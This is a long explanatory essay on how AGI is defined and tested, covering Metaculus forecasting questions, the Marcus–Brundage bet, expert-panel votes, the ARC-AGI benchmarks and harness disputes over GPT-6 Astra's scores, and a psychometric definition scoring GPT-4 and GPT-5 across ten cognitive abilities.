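| Language or knowledge | At least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas | An average of at least 90% across the subjects of MMLU |
| Maths or programming | 75th percentile on SAT maths, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | A high score on APPS, counting only the first program for each problem |
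| Learning or physical skill | Explores all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions that a person could read |

A Winograd schema tests whether a system understands what a pronoun refers to. In "The cat couldn't get through the flap because it was too small", "it" is the flap. If the last word is "fat", "it" is the cat. The SAT is an American university entrance exam, and a maths score of 600 was enough for the 75th percentile in 2016.

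Both questions require a single unified system. For the weak question, that system must be able to explain its reasoning on the SAT, report its progress in the game and name the objects on the screen. A chess program joined to a chatbot would not qualify. By contrast, Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost their bet if one machine had won an olympiad medal and an unrelated one had washed dishes.

The rule is harder to apply now that language models use harnesses with many tools. A model that writes a program to play the game is still directing the work, but a model that uses a separate game-playing system looks more like the assembly of parts that Metaculus wanted to exclude. The early version settles disputes by a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses.

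The general AI question treats MMLU more sensibly than the 2022 bet did. A system that scores only 67% in virology loses less than half a point from its average across 57 subjects, so one bad answer key can't decide the result. Several leading models score above 90%, so this condition is probably met or close to it. The model car task, however, requires a robot, so software that could do every office job in the world would not resolve the question unless it were connected to one.

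### Which conditions block the weak question

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in February 2026 that AI had met every condition for weakly general AI except the Atari game, according to Blockchain News. The outlet is a poor source for the details, and a later article there gave *Breakout* and *Space Invaders* as examples of the game. Current systems could probably get the required scores on the Winograd schemas and the SAT, but Mollick's claim is too generous.

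The Loebner Prize no longer runs, so somebody has to decide what would count as an equivalent test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* reconstructs the format of the 2018 finals, which had four judges, four programs and four people. In each of four rounds, a judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver.

Even a perfect imitation would often fail this test. If each judge could only guess, a program would have about a 31% chance of failing to fool at least two of the four. The condition includes the word "reliably", which presumably means that one win isn't enough, but it doesn't specify how many contests a system must win.

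*On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that this was the hardest of the four conditions because it was the only adversarial one. Metaculus' administrators have said they expect reasonably well-informed judges. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games with ordinary online workers were shorter and easier for the machine, so GPT-5's success in them doesn't settle whether the condition has been met.

The limit on SAT exams in the training data is meant to prevent memorisation, not to measure a system's ability. It was sensible in 2020, when a developer could train a system on a chosen set of maths problems. Developers now train models on huge collections of text, and users of Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* assumed that all of these contain SAT questions. One user doubted that any developer would remove the questions just to meet Metaculus's criteria. The market's creator agreed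 to rely on expert consensus instead of the strict criteria.

A developer could also meet the condition by proving that a model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams, but this would require searching all its training data and publishing the result. A model that can solve olympiad problems doesn't need to have memorised the SAT to do well on it. If the question stays open only because no developer has published such a search, it no longer measures progress in AI.

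*Montezuma's Revenge* is a better test because it requires a system to learn by acting. The system must find its way through the rooms from the picture on the screen, using standard controls, and the limit of 100 hours keeps it from succeeding by endless trial and error. The limit covers play but not reading, so a language model could use any guides to the game in its training data. In late 2025, the related Metaculus question *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which has a limit of 30 minutes, was also still open.

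A developer has little commercial reason to try any of this. Someone must set up the game, measure the playing time and show that the same system can pass the other tests. Under the question's rules, a confident and credible statement from the developers can replace a demonstration, but they would still have to care enough to check whether their system meets the conditions.

### Why the forecast moved later

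In the summer of 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) was spring 2027. A year later it was August 2028, although models had improved a great deal. Blockchain News quotes Mollick as observing in March 2026 that forecasters expected weakly general AI later than they had in November 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

| Date | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI | Source |
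|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony, the question's author on Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

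Much of the delay could come simply from time passing, without any disappointment about AI. In July 2025 forecasters gave a 25% chance that the answer would be a date before 28 December 2025, and a 75% chance that it would be before 9 May 2030. If a forecaster with these beliefs concluded at the end of December that no existing system qualified, and learned nothing else, they would drop the first 25% and scale the remaining 75% up to 100%. Their new median would be the old 62.5th percentile, which falls between May 2027 and May 2030, probably in 2028.

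News of better models should have moved the forecast the other way only if it concerned the unmet conditions, because a question with four conditions resolves when a system has met all of them. Rapid progress in maths makes no difference once the maths condition is easy, and a better model doesn't restart the discontinued Loebner Prize or remove SAT papers from the training data.

The general AI question supports this explanation, because its median moved earlier between October 2025 and July 2026 while the weak question's median moved later. If forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI as a whole, both should have moved later. The general AI question doesn't require *Montezuma's Revenge* and has no limit on SAT exams, so in principle it could resolve first.

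Some people may also be forecasting their own idea of AGI instead of the written conditions, and others may not have updated old forecasts. Both would make the median harder to interpret. The summary method also matters. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, which copies the Metaculus conditions, has shown an expected year of 2036. This is an average, and a small chance of a date late in the century makes an average later by much more than it does a median.

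By 26 October 2026 both medians had moved earlier again, by almost a year for weakly general AI and by about two years for general AI. That day, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Old forecasts could be responsible, but the figure could also make sense under the question's rules, because the answer is the date on which developers first publicly described a successful system, even if the judges decide later. Some forecasters may therefore think that a system able to meet the conditions already exists and that nobody has confirmed it.

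### The Marcus–Brundage list

Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, tried to avoid some of these problems in a December 2024 bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. The two agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general, and Brundage bet that AI systems would be able to do at least eight by the end of 2027.

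Four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, at least in some form:

- following a new film well enough to know when to laugh and to explain the characters' motives
- answering questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text
- writing biographies and obituaries of the length and quality of those in *The New York Times*, without invented facts
- learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours

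Two more require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and reliably producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for users who need not be experts. The last four are to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, make a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

An AI that did the six easier tasks perfectly would still need to do two more for Brundage to win. Only one of the remaining four is about proofs, so he can't win without at least one work or discovery at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. Few people could meet that standard, and a commenter on the bet thought that such feats would show much more than AGI. The bet's human baseline is therefore much higher than that of Metaculus's weak question, which requires only things a typical graduate finds easy.

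The proof task is also harder than it looks. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the two men softened it to 20 papers from different areas, whose proofs rely on results already in formal libraries or need little extra reading. The system must succeed on all 20. If its chance of success were the same for each paper and independent of the others, that chance would have to be about 97% for the system to have an even chance of passing.

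The loser will donate to a charity the winner chooses, giving $2,000 if it is Marcus and $20,000 if it is Brundage. At those odds, Brundage should be at least 91% confident of winning. But both have promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result only determines who picks the charities, and the odds are more a public statement of Brundage's confidence than a financial risk.

A panel that both men accept will decide the result. It can consult anyone and take months to decide. It should judge whether a task is technically feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has done it. This rule would help with a test like *Montezuma's Revenge*, where people could mistake researchers' lack of interest for AI's inability to do the task.

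The panel can also judge how general the successful systems are. The same system doesn't have to complete every task, but ten completely separate ones would not count, and developers may adapt a system to a task at reasonable cost. This is looser than Metaculus' requirement of a single system. It also leaves more room for disagreement. For example, two honest panels might differ on whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer.

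The bet remains open until the end of 2027. *2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Brundage could still win even if that forecast was right, because the bet allows several related systems and runs two years longer.

### Asking a majority of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, goes further and leaves the whole question to a vote. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

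This definition would be hard to test in full, so the institute instead counts AGI as having arrived when a majority of its expert panel, LEAP, agrees that a system fits it. The median expert gives an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100. Including it gives roughly a 20% chance of agreement by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate because the figures are medians across experts, and any one expert may not have given all of them. Still, quoting 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI would make it sound several years closer than their answers imply.

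A vote by experts can settle the question even if a prize is discontinued or an answer key is faulty. Experts can consider evidence that nobody thought of when writing the question and ignore a technicality that no longer matters. But forecasters must now predict the experts' opinions as well as the technology. By 2050 the panel will presumably have different members, who may be harder to impress or may interpret "outperform" differently.

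The wording of the vote matters too. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* criticises the institute for presenting answers to a separate LEAP question as probabilities. The question asks what percentage of panellists will choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. If every expert were certain that 30% of the panel would choose rapid progress, the average answer would be 30%, but the chance of a majority for rapid progress would be zero. The institute later corrected its wording.

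The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability of a majority. The same critic also objected that even the slowest scenario for 2030 described something close to AGI. Panellists who expected less progress than that would still have to choose it, and their votes would appear to support a forecast they thought was much too optimistic.

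## ARC-AGI and the claim that GPT-6 Astra began an AGI era

Most of the tests discussed so far measure skills a system already has. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can make a system highly skilled at almost any single task with enough training data. A program that beats everyone at Go after millions of practice games may be unable to learn draughts. He proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge, the more intelligent one needs less experience to master an unfamiliar task.

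Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds tests around this idea. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Nobody can test every skill, so ARC Prize gives people and AI systems small tasks that are meant to be new to both. It has published three versions of the test, ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3.

### A grid puzzle

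In the first two versions, each task shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get the whole result right. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every task has a different rule, so that nobody can prepare for it.

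In an invented example, the first grid of one pair contains three blue shapes, made of two, three and five cells. The second grid contains only the five-cell shape, now red. The next pair starts with four blue shapes, and again only the largest remains, in red. In both pairs the largest shape is also the lowest, so the rule might be to keep the lowest shape. A third pair, with the largest shape at the top, rules this out. The solver then gets a grid with six blue shapes and must return only the largest, in red.

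This puzzle requires ideas such as "object" and "larger", which children usually have before the age of four, but no language or facts. Two people who tried the private tasks in ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but more complicated rules, so the average solving time rose from about 30 seconds to about 300. At least two untrained people solved each of its tasks.

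### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

In one game, called s5i5, the player can lengthen, shorten or rotate coloured parts by clicking on certain cells. A new player, who doesn't know this, might click on one cell and see a part grow, then click on another and see something turn. After a few more clicks she knows roughly what the controls do, but she still has to guess which arrangement wins the level. The first level of each game is easy enough that she may find out partly by luck. *Schema* (2026) explains that later levels recombine the same mechanics into harder puzzles, so she has to remember what she has learned and plan ahead.

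The score depends on how many actions the AI takes, and thinking between actions doesn't affect it. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it and divides this by the number the AI used. It then squares the result and limits the credit for using fewer actions than people. An AI that needs 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. The squaring is meant to penalise systems that try everything until something works.

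Later levels count for more, with weights from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. Suppose an agent matches people on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions as people on the next two, and never finishes the last. Taking twice as many actions earns a quarter of a level's weight, so the agent scores (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1)/15, or about 32%, although it completed 80% of the levels.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games because it kept only those that at least two of ten members of the public finished. That figure isn't on the same scale as the test's scores, and people who failed a level don't affect its baseline. An ordinary person would therefore probably score well below 100% overall. The best AI systems scored below 1% when the test came out.

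ARC Prize also changed the human baseline after the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original baseline as the second-best of ten players, which is harder to match than the median. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% in that launch report and 0.50% in the paper's April revision. The change made no practical difference for a model scoring near zero, but "human-level" now means matching less able players than it did in March.

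### Three versions and their scores

| Version | Human result | Early AI scores | Later AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | About 20% in a 2020 contest | 53.5% in a 2024 contest; 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | At least two people solved each task | 0% for language models without reasoning; single digits with it | 24% in a 2025 contest; 90.4% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 |
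| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | At least two of ten people finished each game | 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026; 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in September, depending on the harness |

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years, even as they grew enormously, until OpenAI's reasoning models arrived in late 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) said that people would have to update all their intuitions about what AI can do. ARC Prize concluded that these models had some fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) but did not conclude that they were AGI.

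By January 2026 Chollet and colleagues were more suspicious of high scores, arguing that systems could now overfit to the test without seeing any of its private questions. A developer could have a model write and solve puzzles in the same style, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of such puzzles, the model would have trained on something close to almost any new one. *ARC Prize 2025* calls this knowledge overfitting and says it could happen by accident or on purpose.

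The evidence came from Google's Gemini 3. ARC Prize had sent it grids of plain numbers without naming the test or mentioning colours, but its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC material, which is unsurprising because the public tasks had been online for years. It doesn't show how much of Gemini's score came from that training, and Chollet and colleagues admit that they can't measure this.

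ARC Prize tried to prevent the problem in ARC-AGI-3 by making only 25 games public and keeping 110 private, most of them with different mechanics from the public ones. Scores stayed near zero for a few months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and the blogger Alberto pointed out in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the trend continued, models would saturate the benchmark before the end of the year.

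Claude Opus 5 followed with 30.2% later that month. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize credited the gain to stronger logical reasoning. But Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same type. Two games are not many, and the Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained on, but knowledge overfitting would produce this pattern.

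### What the harness remembers

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize excluded scores from specially built harnesses from its official leaderboard because of an experiment with one such harness, which researchers at Duke University had designed around a few of the public games. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence in the first result probably came from the researchers.

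A harness can also lower a model's score, as OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The 13.3% is higher than the official 7.8%, probably because OpenAI used the easier public games.

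Chollet mostly accepted the complaint. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test but considered it fair to use general settings that are available to any customer. Scores are harder to compare when companies use different settings, but he thought this acceptable as long as they reported the settings and the cost.

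ARC Prize therefore tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, with two harnesses. Under the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations so that earlier discoveries aren't lost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on the 55 semi-private games for each level of reasoning effort.

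| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

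TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no extra reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. On this test, memory mattered more than reasoning effort. Memory may also explain why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. With none, it perhaps did its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness can carry forward.

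On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Many reports instead compared Sol's score with the 99.9% Astra achieved on a different harness.

The right figure to use, 62.7% or 99.9%, depends on the question. The Standard result of 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies because they all get the same simple interface. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. TNW concludes that the 99.9% was scored by an assembled system rather than by the model alone, which is what OpenAI sells.

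I think the adapter result is the fairer comparison with people. The human players didn't forget their plans after every move, and a person who did would play badly without being any less intelligent. Unlike the Duke harness, the adapter contains no strategies for the games. TNW reports that it uses documented features any developer can call, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls it inaccessible to rival developers. The 99.9% describes a system and not a bare model, but the system is general-purpose, and people asking whether AGI exists should care about systems.

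Astra may not have been the first to clear the games this way. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level with a harness from Nvidia. Strands Agents claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' own harness. That score apparently comes from the public games, where a program that only replays human moves can score 100%.

### How much the efficiency result shows

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it won. Instead, leading systems tend either to misunderstand a game completely or to play it about as efficiently as people.

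*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different agent, which cleared 143 of the 183 public levels. On those levels, it typically used 23% fewer actions than people. The paper attributes the pattern to perceiving the scene being harder than planning, since a model receives numbers where a person sees a picture. If this is right, the efficiency score mostly measures the same thing as the completion rate, which is whether the system worked out the game at all.

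An action count also leaves out the cost of thinking. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra cost roughly 20 times as much per game as people did, although prices tend to fall.

Earlier experience is a bigger problem for Chollet's definition, which is about how much a system learns relative to what it already knows. A person who has played thousands of puzzle games would need fewer moves than a beginner because of practice, not greater intelligence. Astra appeared more than five months after the format became public, and outsiders don't know how many similar games it had practised. The private games limit this advantage but can't remove it, because a developer can invent games with many different mechanics and train on them.

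Even so, the result is hard to dismiss, because practice on lookalike games would not by itself explain why the same model scored 37 points higher on the same private games when it had access to its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's replays show Astra writing compact notes for each game, with the position of every control and an ordered plan. In a separate test where it could run code, it played a maze game called tu93 by building a program for navigation, then one for combat and one for moving patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

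### Brockman, Huang and the missing threshold

At the launch Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might one day date AGI's creation to around then, and perhaps to Astra. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he considered Astra's ability to operate a computer particularly important. On 7 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so both men had a commercial interest in the claim.

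AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, test or threshold. This makes the claims impossible to check. OpenAI's charter uses economically valuable work as its standard, and a score on puzzle games is very indirect evidence about that. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

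ARC Prize did not support the claim either. It called Astra's performance a step change and a major milestone, but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It said it had warned when ARC-AGI-3 launched that saturating the test would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in the world. Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

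The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, responded to the missing threshold by comparing Astra with tests that researchers have proposed. These include the Turing test, tests of whether a robot can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen or earn a degree, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which requires machines to do the jobs people are paid to do. They also include Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, which Marcus cited in his reply to Huang.

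Astra did well on some of the newer benchmarks, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but it scored only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business tasks across several applications. Nobody had tested it on many of the other proposed tests. For the Turing test, the comparison used results from earlier GPT models.

The AGI Society also separates what Astra can do from what OpenAI can do. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed proof of a famous problem about fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. Abilities spread across several systems don't show that any one of them is general. But the gaps in the comparison come from tests that nobody has run, so they leave Brockman's claim unsupported and don't refute it.

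Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, was more confident that the claim was wrong. He told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He also doubted that there will ever be a single test for AGI. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected that the term AGI has no definition stable enough to test a claim against. If she is right, Walsh can't say that Astra falls short of AGI any more than Brockman can say that it qualifies.

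Other critics questioned OpenAI's published figures, several of which the company changed after the launch. It changed Astra's rate of invented answers from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, blamed "benchmaxxing", or repeating a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI defended the company, saying that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a release. The dispute hardly affects the ARC-AGI-3 results, because ARC Prize ran those tests itself and published every setting.

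A better objection is that Astra didn't improve on everything. At launch it scored 61 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. It did worse than Sol on some tests of office work and customer support. TNW reports that the firm soon replaced the index with a version that has harder tasks and more private test sets, so the tie with Sol may not hold on it.

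### When nobody can find an easy task that AI fails

By ARC Prize's own criterion, which Chollet stated in December 2024, AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. Each version of ARC-AGI is an attempt to create such tasks. TBPN Digest (2026) reports that ARC Prize had started on a fourth version by March and planned a fifth.

The criterion is attractive because developers can't train for it as they do for a fixed test, since the people looking for gaps can always look elsewhere. It also fits Walsh's bet about the eight-year-old. Epoch AI's furniture-manual task is the kind of task he has in mind, although the low scores on it predate Astra.

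But it is much easier to show that this criterion has not been met than to show that it has. One task that is easy for people but hard for AI shows that AGI has not arrived, while a failure to find one might only mean that the designers lacked time, money or imagination. Developing ARC-AGI-3 took an in-house game studio, 414 candidate games and 486 human testers. ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for AI for about five years, and ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months. Such tasks are probably getting harder to find, but each time AI has caught up, somebody has found another.

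ARC Prize would also have to define "easy" and decide whether physical tasks count. A game that two of ten people finish is possible for humans but hardly easy for ordinary people. If physical tasks count, a highly intelligent system could fail because it has no robot body to tie shoelaces with.

The criterion is stricter than matching people. People fail at many tasks that are trivial for a machine, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them from general intelligence. Yet a machine with its own odd weaknesses would fail the criterion, however capable it was otherwise. The criterion is also too lenient, because it tests only what people find easy. Learning to be a nurse is not easy for anyone, so a system could pass every task that is easy for people and still lack the ability to learn a profession, which ARC Prize's own definition of AGI requires.

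ARC Prize may be moving away from the criterion. After Astra, it said it was exploring how to test recursive self-improvement, where an AI improves itself, and open-ended innovation. Most people can't do the first and would not find the second easy, so a system could fail such a test even if it could do every task that people find easy.

Somebody would have to limit the search to turn the criterion into an operational definition. ARC Prize could run a year-long contest with a large prize for anyone who submits a new task that at least nine in ten untrained adults solve within 20 minutes and a named AI system fails. The developers would have to freeze the system before the contest began. The organisers would keep the tasks secret and let the system retain its own reasoning, as people do.

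If independent designers submitted 300 tasks that people found easy and the system solved them all, this would be good evidence that it fails less than 1% of the easy tasks such designers think of. A system that failed 1% of them would solve 300 in a row only about 5% of the time. The result would not cover tasks that nobody thought of, but it could be used to resolve a forecasting question.

The organisers should also test variations of each task. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that right answers and few actions don't establish that a system is adapting its reasoning, and proposes changing tasks in controlled ways. In the invented puzzle about blue shapes, a tester could swap the colours, or change the examples so that the smallest shape remains instead of the largest. A system that understands the puzzle should apply the same rule after the first change and a new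 rule after the second. If it fails when the colours change or keeps choosing the largest shape, its original answer probably came more from practice than from learning.

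## Cognitive profiles and composite scores

ARC-AGI tests how well a system works out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle. A system could do this perfectly and still be unable to follow a conversation by ear or remember it the next day. Anyone who defines AGI as matching people across the range of cognitive tasks therefore needs a list of what that range includes. Psychologists have spent more than a century developing such lists to test people, and some AI researchers now borrow from these lists.

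*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks also led the work on MMLU. His 32 co-authors include Gary Marcus, who bet against Miles Brundage, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who studies the structure of human abilities.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Researchers give many tests to many people and look for scores that rise and fall together. People who do well on one vocabulary test, for example, tend to do well on another, so psychologists infer a common ability behind both. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major IQ tests that psychologists give to one person at a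 time now follow this theory, at least implicitly.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes one version of the theory as having 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and physical coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical ones because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. They use ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The table gives the scores as a percentage of the marks available for each ability.

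| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a set of shapes | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 20 | 40 |
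| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a novel draft from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape can't fold into a cube | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 30 | 30 |
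| **Total (average)** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has its own marking scheme. Reasoning, for instance, is worth ten points, with four for induction (finding a rule from examples), two each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 lost two of the induction points and the adaptation point, which involves guessing how to sort cards when the only feedback is "right" or "wrong".

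Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of publishing a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, and solving the published examples isn't enough to earn the marks. This makes the definition harder to train for than MMLU, but two careful graders may score the same system differently.

The pass mark is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues specify that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, not someone with a college degree. Many graduates would lose points because they have forgotten their calculus and never knew the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule. GPT-5's 57% therefore doesn't mean it had 57% of a typical graduate's abilities.

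In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a comparable score for a 2026 model. *A minimal dynamical model*, from November 2026, relies on the scores in the original paper. Newer models have probably closed some of GPT-5's gaps. For example, GPT-5 lost points for induction, but a model from July 2026 scored 90% on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that it would not lose the same points.

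### The missing 43 points

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, reviewed the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points and estimated what it would take to fix each one. Khoja also co-wrote the definition. Much of the trouble was with visual tasks. On a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people averaged 88.9%. On a test that asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did little better than chance.

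Some of the lost reasoning points may also have come from poor visual perception. When testers described the puzzles of a visual IQ test in words, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher than they did with the pictures, and higher than most people. If failing to see a puzzle lowers a system's scores for both vision and reasoning, the ten scores don't measure ten separate abilities.

Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except long-term memory storage. GPT-5 didn't learn from its conversations because its training was already over, and they thought fixing this would take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

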